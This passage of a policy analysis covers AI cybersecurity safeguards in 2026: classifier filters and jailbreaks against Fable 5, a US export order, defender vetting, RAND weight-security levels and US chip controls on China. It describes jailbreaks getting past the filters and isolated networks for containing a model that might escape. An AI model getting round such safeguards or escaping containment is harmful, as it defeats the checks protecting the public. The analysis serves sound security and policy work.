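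### Fable 5: filters that cannot see who is asking

On 2 June, when it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that it had not built safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone. Fable's safeguards gave up a good deal of precision, so the release conflicts less with the earlier statement than it appears to.

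Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous hacking work. They block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a piece of software, which could come from its owner or a thief. Anthropic also added a safety margin by having the classifiers block many requests that are probably innocent. A trick that gets past the classifiers will therefore usually unlock only requests in that margin.

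Both attackers in 2025 falsely claimed to be doing authorised tests, and a filter cannot check such a claim. Fable's classifiers avoid the need to check by blocking the whole category of work. This also blocks genuine testers, as Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged to Axios at the launch.

Anthropic does not expect the filters to stop every jailbreak, meaning a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It aims to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to develop, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate. In Sytsma's terms, this raises the price of the capability, which should stop a criminal with a modest budget more often than an intelligence service that can pay a team to work on a jailbreak for months. Filters also give no protection if a spy steals the model's weights.

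### The June export order

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not immediately check its customers' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

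The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to point out several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same problems. Several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration code.

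If that is right, the technique gave people in China only an ability that a Chinese company already offered. The order covered much more than the technique because it withheld both models entirely, and Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting flaws. But only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic had designed Fable's filters to hold that skill back. The government still had some reason for caution. Researchers had found a way past the safeguards within days, and Anthropic thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a range of harmful abilities. Officials could not know on 12 June what else the technique might unlock. But the public has mostly Anthropic's account of the evidence, and Anthropic wanted its products back on sale.

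A ban by nationality is also a poor way to stop a foreign state, because a spy with false American papers would pass. It shuts out a French hospital's security team but lets in an American criminal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. Such controls might make a future ban less disruptive, since a company could cut off only the customers it covered, but nationality would still be a poor guide to who is dangerous.

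The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June, in a letter reported by Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", all of them American. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos returned only for the approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for the rest. Glasswing's June expansion had added organisations in more than fifteen countries, so the defenders who waited longest included foreign partners whom Anthropic had already vetted.

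Anthropic had to make concessions. It trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, at the cost of blocking more innocent requests during ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
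- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. An agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown, but only if the government had accepted Anthropic's scoring.

The order affected other developers too. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in late June only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request.

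### Vetting the defenders

Filters that look only at the request cannot distinguish a security tester from a criminal, so Anthropic began checking who the user is. Another approach is to give users no direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that in August the company began running Mythos 5 inside security products that return a warning or a suggested patch and cannot be instructed to do anything else. A criminal who buys such a product gets very little help with an attack, and Anthropic does not have to verify the customer's identity.

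Security professionals who need the model itself can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | Users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test by attacking | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
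| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None, because of a joint review with the US government |

An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. That should deter many criminals, who would rather not identify themselves. It is a weaker obstacle for a government, which can issue genuine documents to its own people and register a company. Red Team Access also requires evidence such as certified testers, background checks and past work, but an intelligence service could assemble most of it given time. Specialized Access is the only tier at which Anthropic consults the US government on every applicant, and the US government may know about front companies that Anthropic does not.

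The programme requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December. Under these rules, the attacker who used a stolen key for three weeks would have had at most a week before needing to steal another. This works equally well against states and criminals, and it requires little from honest customers beyond some technical work.

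In November, Anthropic again offered one underlying model in two versions, Fable for all users and Mythos for organisations that apply (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Test results suggest that safeguards are a more important barrier than restricting access to the top model. On two hacking tests in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the cheaper Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6 and 81.3 per cent, above the 61.7 and 78.3 per cent of Mythos 5.1, a restricted model. Anyone can buy Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on. If those safeguards failed, the public would have a model about as capable as the one Anthropic had recently reserved for vetted defenders.

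### The November pause

On 30 November Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April the company had similarly held back Mythos Preview until it had better filters. Defenders lose less from the pause than they did from the June order, because existing models remain on sale and organisations can still apply for Mythos 5.2.

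Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers choose. That is largely true of Anthropic's own models but less true of the field as a whole, since an attacker can pick the developer with the weakest safeguards. In June, Axios was already describing China as close to having a rival to Mythos, and Chinese companies continued to publish open-weight models comparable to Opus 4.8. The pause will hold back actors who depend on commercial services until another developer releases a similar model with weaker filters, which may be only months away.

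Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). For someone who worries mainly about rival states, the delay matters more than the decision to withhold a finished model from the public. Withholding it gives up little of Anthropic's lead, because the company still has the model and can share it with chosen defenders, but delaying the next one gives up some of that lead unless Chinese developers slow down too.

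## Protecting model weights: security against criminals or against intelligence services

A developer can vet its customers, filter their requests or hold back a release only while it controls the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of these safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Preventing theft costs money and slows research, to a degree that depends mostly on whether the developer wants to keep out criminals or intelligence services.

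### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most of the debate uses a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The study focused on weights because they contain the results of all the data, research and computing that went into a model. A thief needs only chips and some knowledge of the model's design to use them. RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens.

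The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. With the experts' help, they estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They then defined five security levels, one for each class.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Typical attackers | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who try many targets at random | Not specified |
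| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Skilled individuals, and strong groups that make only a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, corporate spies | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Four |
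| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in the few operations they care about most | Eight |

The scale ranks operations rather than organisations, so a major intelligence service belongs in both of the last two rows. SL4 should stop its routine operations but not the few it gives top priority. A developer therefore has to guess how high a priority its model is for a government, and that priority changes as the model becomes more valuable.

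RAND defines a system at each of its first four security levels as one that will likely stop the attackers that level is designed for. Its definition of SL5 is more cautious, requiring only a plausible claim that the system stops most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

Even a strong defence can fail if attackers keep trying. If a defence stops 95 per cent of a state's operations and the state tries ten times in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. The chance is about the same for a defence that stops 99 per cent of criminal attempts but faces fifty of them.

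The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Public evidence cannot settle this disagreement, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

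### The case for stopping at SL3 or SL4

Hendrycks has called security against superpowers "a remarkably daunting task" and said it is arguably much less crucial than security against non-state actors and insiders, which needs SL3 or SL4. Keeping out a determined superpower would slow American companies as they compete with foreign ones. Many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries, and many others could not get a security clearance. His deterrence plan can also work even if a rival's spies get in.

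The difference between SL3 and SL4 is important, though, because the scale includes state-sponsored groups only from its fourth level up. North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, according to figures RAND relayed. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny dangerous AI to pariah states as well as terrorists, so their plan needs SL4.

The main reply to Hendrycks is that a rival state that steals a model's weights gets the whole result of a training run at once. If it could steal each new model, a cap on its chips would no longer delay its access to new models, though it would still have fewer chips to run them on.

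This gain depends on how far behind the state is. If its own companies trail by six months, a stolen model saves them about six months of work. That might be tolerable with today's models, but a model that can do AI research could help the thief build the next one, so a single theft could be worth much more. One reader of *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argued in a comment for extreme security by the time AI substantially speeds up AI research. The reader considered this the most important extra step if powerful AI arrives soon.

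Criminals are also getting better tools. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author of the 2024 RAND study, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more dangerous and proposes a national effort to reach SL5. If AI gives criminal groups some of the abilities that only states have now, a company that stops at SL3 could no longer keep them out.

### What SL5 would require

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first detailed draft of what such a defence would involve. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from leading AI companies. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate its protections within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as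 buildings, chips and staff vetting.

Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main expected use is at a company close to automating AI research.

- The company does its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world.
- Inside that network, only small "weight enclaves" handle the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only approved code and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave.
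- The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and at least two authorised people must be present in the most sensitive areas.
- Staff fall into five grades, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each.
- AI chips protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Current commercial chips fall short of this.
- All outside data waits in quarantine for screening, because an attacker could use it to corrupt a model.

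Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how much this would slow research, but several of the rules clearly would. Engineers could not write and test code interactively on the systems that hold the weights. Large data transfers between enclaves would require encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft also leaves two problems open. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect malicious data from a sophisticated attacker.

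A company that leads by only a few months cannot ignore a slowdown. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival state's best laboratory, and SL5 slows its research by 20 per cent. The developer would lose 2.4 months of its lead each year, while a theft would erase the whole lead. For a developer that cares only about its lead, SL5 is worthwhile if it cuts the annual chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. If better tools reduced the slowdown to 5 per cent, the threshold would fall to 10 points.

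Companies have begun to find out what isolated networks cost. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company doubted such networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to test their effect on productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic's October safety roadmap (2026) gave no figure for the cost, and the company had postponed the matching physical security in favour of other work.

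OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tighter security in the company's research systems. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the monitored workloads.

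OpenAI did this mainly to contain its own models, which had become dangerously good at hacking. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that defences against a misbehaving AI and a foreign state overlap substantially. Isolating a network makes it harder for a model to escape and for a thief to steal the weights. Companies may therefore pay for part of SL5 whether or not they worry about spies, which weakens the argument that it costs too much. Containment would do little, however, to reveal that a foreign service had recruited an engineer.

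### Guarding the weights but not the ideas

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Brundage argues that companies could give up on protecting most research ideas and concentrate on the weights of their most capable models. Brundage disagrees with "security doomers", who believe that sophisticated states will steal whatever they want, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. But Brundage agrees that companies could not accept a slowdown of, say, 50 per cent, and that requiring clearances for everyone would exclude foreign researchers whom American companies depend on.

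Weights are easier to guard than training methods because the files are enormous and very few people need access to them. If a model takes up two terabytes and a physical limit lets only one megabit a second leave the data centre, copying the weights out would take about six months. The same link could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough to serve about 600 people at 50 tokens a second each. But a page of notes about a new training method would get out in a fraction of a second.

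A limit this tight would suit a model that only a company's own researchers use, but a public service with millions of customers needs far more traffic. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought this measure would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* supports Brundage's pessimism about ideas. Ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. The study proposes a separate five-level scale of what protecting them would take, but the scale is not a recommendation that companies pay for that protection.

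Brundage points to nuclear weapons and the most valuable cryptographic keys as things that people both use and protect, at great expense. The goal for AI would be to make stealing a model much more expensive than building one. Governments could fund some of the research so that each company does not have to solve the same problems alone.

Guarding only the weights does not stop a rival that learns the ideas and has enough chips from training its own equivalent model. Brundage responds that ideas are of little use without computing hardware, which governments can control more easily. Guarding the weights alone therefore works best against a state that is short of chips.

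### Which thieves the companies promise to stop

Anthropic's May 2025 policy set a standard called ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, the company had to be "highly protected against non-state attackers". The standard covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees, along with state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider recruited or coerced by a state. The standard therefore comes close to SL3 but leaves out some of the most dangerous insiders.

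Anthropic explained the exclusion in its changelog. It feared that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, and thought this was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing its filters than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to that risk. This reasoning makes sense for weapons that many novices might attempt to build, but a state needs only one copy of the weights, which a single recruited employee could steal.

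The July 2026 policy keeps these protections as a minimum. As AI research becomes automated, Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. More broadly, it recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies or states inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. If that worked, a treaty could replace some of the most expensive security.

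OpenAI bases its security controls on what a model can do. Its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, a High rating in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls. At the time, OpenAI had not specified what a Critical rating would require. Its August 2026 statement about a model that might be Critical for hacking describes isolation and monitoring in some detail but does not name the kinds of thief they should stop, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is promising to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

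Google DeepMind plans around small actors for weapons, which would probably mean a level below SL3 on the five-level scale, and around states for hacking, which would probably mean at least SL4. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found that every policy it studied committed the developer to stronger protection for weights as models become more dangerous. These commitments don't require every company to reach the same level of security, and a company can keep its commitment without ever reaching SL5.

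### Where companies stand and what thieves have taken

The outside reviews that Faisal described would put OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3. Anthropic disputes them, but in its own roadmap it says only that it expects its measures to protect weights against most attackers, and that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Its deadline for a broad improvement in security is July 2027, and the SL5 Task Force aims to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029. If these dates hold, the models that states would most want to steal will exist a year or more before SL5 does. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model would narrow this gap by weeks.

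Few cases of lost weights are publicly known. RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. In 2023 a Meta language model spread online after Meta shared it with approved researchers. In early 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that another model had leaked. Neither leak required a foreign intelligence service.

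These cases fit the view that companies should deal with insiders and careless partners first. They are weak evidence about states because, as RAND warned, counting only detected attacks underestimates the most advanced ones.

### If a state steals a model anyway

A company might conclude that the strongest states will get its weights whatever it does, and then wonder why it should bother to keep out criminals. The answer depends on how well the state guards its copy. Once it has one, criminals can steal from either the developer or the state. If *p* and *q* are the chances that they succeed against each in a given year, and the two are independent, the chance that they get a copy is

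1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The table uses illustrative numbers.

| Developer's security against criminals | State guards its copy well (*q* = 5%) | State guards its copy badly (*q* = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (*p* = 60%) | 62% | 76% |
| Good (*p* = 5%) | 10% | 43% |
| Very good (*p* = 1%) | 6% | 41% |

If the state guards its copy well, whether criminals get the model still depends on the developer's security. Moving from weak to good security cuts their chance from 62 to 10 per cent. If the state guards its copy badly, the same move still helps a good deal, but further improvement achieves almost nothing because criminals will steal the state's copy instead. In that case, even someone who worries only about terrorists has a reason to stop states from stealing models.

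A government that steals a frontier model has good reasons to protect it, since a leak could expose the theft and give the model to the government's enemies, but it may still fail to keep the model secure. Even the US National Security Agency, one of the most capable intelligence services in the world, lost some of its hacking tools. The makers of the WannaCry ransomware used one of them in a 2017 attack that, by RAND's figures, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A government might also share a stolen model with contractors, companies or the criminals it protects, which would give thieves more places to steal it from.

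The victim's government could try to help the thief guard its copy. Brundage notes that countries with better nuclear security already help others protect their weapons, because almost nobody benefits from unsecured ones. A state that denies stealing a model could hardly accept help guarding it, but it could accept general advice on securing AI models if the advice were open to every developer.

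## US chip controls on China, and the open models Chinese developers release

A state that cannot steal an American model can still train its own. Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI development by restricting its access to the chips needed for training. These rules are the main way the United States uses control over compute to limit a state. They also affect the risk of terrorism, though less directly, because Chinese companies publish many of the models they train, and terrorists could use them.

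### Four years of chip rules

The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China as early as 2019, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, also restricted advanced AI chips and items for supercomputers. A year later it published three rules updating these controls, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

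Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company operates in Malaysia or Singapore. Greenberg Traurig reported that the Bureau issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that this rule still applied. Quartz (2026) linked the guidance to questions about whether Chinese AI companies had been getting high-end chips through their operations abroad.

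In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a broader rule, the AI Diffusion framework, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped how much computing power most countries could import. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) also lists new controls on the weights of closed models and security obligations for approved data centres. The weight controls did not apply to open models. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI "out of the hands of malicious actors". That phrase could cover terrorists, but a cap on a country's imports does little to stop a small buyer inside it.

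The framework never took practical effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the administration also loosened an older control on sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has officials judge each sale separately instead of presuming they will refuse it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an American third party, checks on the customer and safeguards against remote use by others.

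By then Chinese companies were also renting computing power in third countries, which let them train models on Nvidia chips without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after the chips arrive. Existing providers that do not get a licence by 17 February 2027 face future export restrictions.

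The licence requirement starts at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that allows for the precision of the arithmetic, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. The operator has to add up the chips across data centres that share work over a network, so it cannot stay under the limit by splitting one training run between two linked sites. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites to serve customers or run separate experiments, but it would struggle to train one large model that way.

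The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for the rule concern states. It fears models that support military and intelligence work, such as developing weapons of mass destruction or coordinating cyber-espionage. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

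| Step | Actor it targets | What a small group would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022, updated in 2023 | China's government and companies | Nothing, unless it bought advanced chips in China or another embargoed country |
| Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Rival states, and countries that might pass chips to them | Nothing, since nobody enforced it |
| Easing of January 2026 | Chinese buyers, on more lenient terms | Nothing |
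| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chinese companies that rent computing abroad | Nothing in most countries |

Under the November rule, sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except to American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. The Bureau considers the risk of smuggling through these five countries unusually high. The rule might inconvenience a small group there, which would have as much trouble as a local university in buying even a few chips legally.

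Renting enough chips to run a large open model remains easy. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which just fits in the memory of 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Running the model takes somewhat more than 35 chips, but the threshold in the November rule is over 20 times that number. The rule also would not apply to a group based in Europe, because it covers customers according to the location of their headquarters or parent company.

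The rule also does not seem to limit other people's use of Chinese models on American chips. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argued that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives those models a way to spread.

### A chip policy aimed at small groups

A government worried mainly about terrorists would ask different questions but use some of the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed several of these tools, including licences that record each resale and chips that can report their location.

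| Measure | Aimed at a rival state | Aimed at small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Reveal large shipments that have moved to China | Reveal single servers that have left their registered owner |
| Ownership records | Trace the parent company of a large buyer | Follow resales of a few chips at a time |
| Customer checks | Establish where a customer has its headquarters | Establish who the customer is and what it is running |

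The November rule already requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. A terrorist group using a company registered in London would pass this check. To catch it, a data centre would have to know what its customers were doing with the chips, even those who rent a few dozen, including many universities and start-ups.

Investigating small buyers would take much more work than investigating smuggling to China. Fortune reported in November 2026 on a smuggling scandal over $2.5 billion of chips for China. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that is about 62,500 chips. An agency worried about China has one large case to investigate. If the same chips went to small groups that each bought an eight-chip server, the agency would have about 7,800 cases, nearly all involving harmless buyers. The burden of investigating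 cases grows fastest in RAND's cost model, which explains why a government might leave small buyers to the companies that rent out chips.

Some measures would help against both kinds of actor. Chips that report their location make smuggling to China harder, whatever the size of the shipment. Other measures do almost nothing against one of them. Counting the total computing power that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia will not find a terrorist, and studying what a customer with 40 chips is running reveals little about China's position in AI.

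### Compute, smuggling and the lag of Chinese models

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. China's share is about 18 per cent by number of chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), so the average AI chip in China has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere. The same report put the American share of new compute at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, so the gap is still growing.

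These figures probably understate what Chinese companies can use, because a chip that Moonshot rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian and smugglers try to keep their chips out of the records. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), a Chinese state media report, uses a measure more favorable to China. It quotes a Chinese engineering academician who put the country at 21 per cent of global computing capacity and the United States at 46 per cent. That total appears to cover more than AI chips, but it also puts China well behind the United States.

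US chip controls are only part of the reason China has less computing power than the United States. American technology companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones on data centres even without the controls. Still, the controls help explain why China's chips are weaker, and some Chinese developers blame them directly. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, saying that money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

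Chinese models have lagged American ones by much less than the difference in compute might suggest. DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and it performed about as well. Kimi K3 also came close to leading American systems (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). The gap was wider on hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack, and it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems.

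Some of this success comes from better algorithms and some from American chips and models. Cornelißen relayed a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3's development. Yu described allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled hardware and extracted abilities from American models while developing K3. If the allegations are true, K3 shows what a Chinese company can do under leaky controls, but may be weak evidence of what it could do under tight ones.

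### Distillation and Moonshot's longer wait

American companies have recently made their models harder to distill. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Constantin (2026) recounts in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began to distil Google's and Meta's instead. The safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore slowed Moonshot but did not stop it, and they will achieve less if any company with a strong model leaves it easier to copy.

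The November chip rule could have a larger effect. According to unnamed people familiar with the company, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, which would delay its next model, Kimi K4, to around the middle of 2027. Complete loss is the worst case, since the rule allows some rented computing and lets data centres apply for licences. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers and is trying to rent more capacity in Europe, though the European search may not help much because the rule applies to foreign data centres everywhere. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months.

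Longer gaps between Moonshot's releases would give defenders against small actors more time to adapt. Suppose that each release can do whatever the best American model could do six months earlier. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, a new dangerous ability reaches the public 6 to 12 months after it first appears, or 9 months on average. If it releases one a year, the wait is 6 to 18 months, or 12 on average. Doubling the gap would therefore add about three months to the adaptation buffer.

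That gain could easily disappear. If Z.ai also published a comparable model once a year, halfway between Moonshot's releases, the public would still get a new one every six months. Z.ai is less exposed to the rule than Moonshot because it has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips. The controls lengthen the buffer only if they slow every company that publishes strong models, because a terrorist can use the newest one available. But a government concerned with China's overall position gains something from slowing even one company.

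### A decisive lead or faster substitutes

Supporters of the controls think compute gives the leader a lasting advantage. Egan argued that the country with the most compute can train the most advanced systems, run them at scale and carry out the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. Each of these helps with the next model, so the lead reinforces itself. The argument becomes stronger if AI systems do much of the research, because a country with more chips can then run more AI researchers. On Epoch's figures, the United States could run about seven for every one in China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, puts self-improving AI at the centre of the debate over controls.

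The US lead has not been decisive so far. After four years of controls, and with about a seventh of America's compute, Chinese developers were only months behind. Supporters of the controls can reply that they leaked badly during those years, and that a few months could be decisive once AI speeds up its own development. That may be right, but it depends on AI reaching that point and on the US government enforcing the controls until then. The Trump administration both loosened and tightened its controls on China in 2026.

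Critics expect the controls to push China into building its own chip industry. Egan, who supports export controls, shares some of this concern and wants Washington to promote American technology abroad as well as restrict it. China's main state fund for semiconductors has nearly $100 billion. Even close American allies have called for computing power that does not depend on the United States. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers already have more than half of their home market for AI chips. Analysts expect that share to reach 90 per cent (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

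Market share is weak evidence that substitutes are succeeding, though. If China bought 80 units of foreign computing power and made 20 of its own, and controls then cut the foreign supply to 20, the domestic share would rise from 20 to 50 per cent even though Chinese production hadn't changed and the total had fallen from 100 to 40. The amount of computing power Chinese chips provide is a better test, and by that measure the gap is large. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that a major data centre using Huawei's chips has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. Epoch AI has also estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors, which gives Beijing a reason to build its own industry whatever Washington does.

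Much of the disagreement over chip controls is about timing. If the most important advances in AI come within two or three years, Chinese chip factories are unlikely to catch up before then, and the controls will have held China back during the period that mattered most. If those advances take fifteen years, the controls may mostly have helped create a rival supply chain that the United States cannot restrict.

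The controls also use up diplomatic goodwill. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the November rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Rhodium Group thought a middle path between making deals with Beijing and strict enforcement was more likely than either. That path might combine the drawbacks of both, with enough enforcement to encourage substitutes and enough exceptions to let Chinese developers keep up.

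### Open release passes the models to everyone

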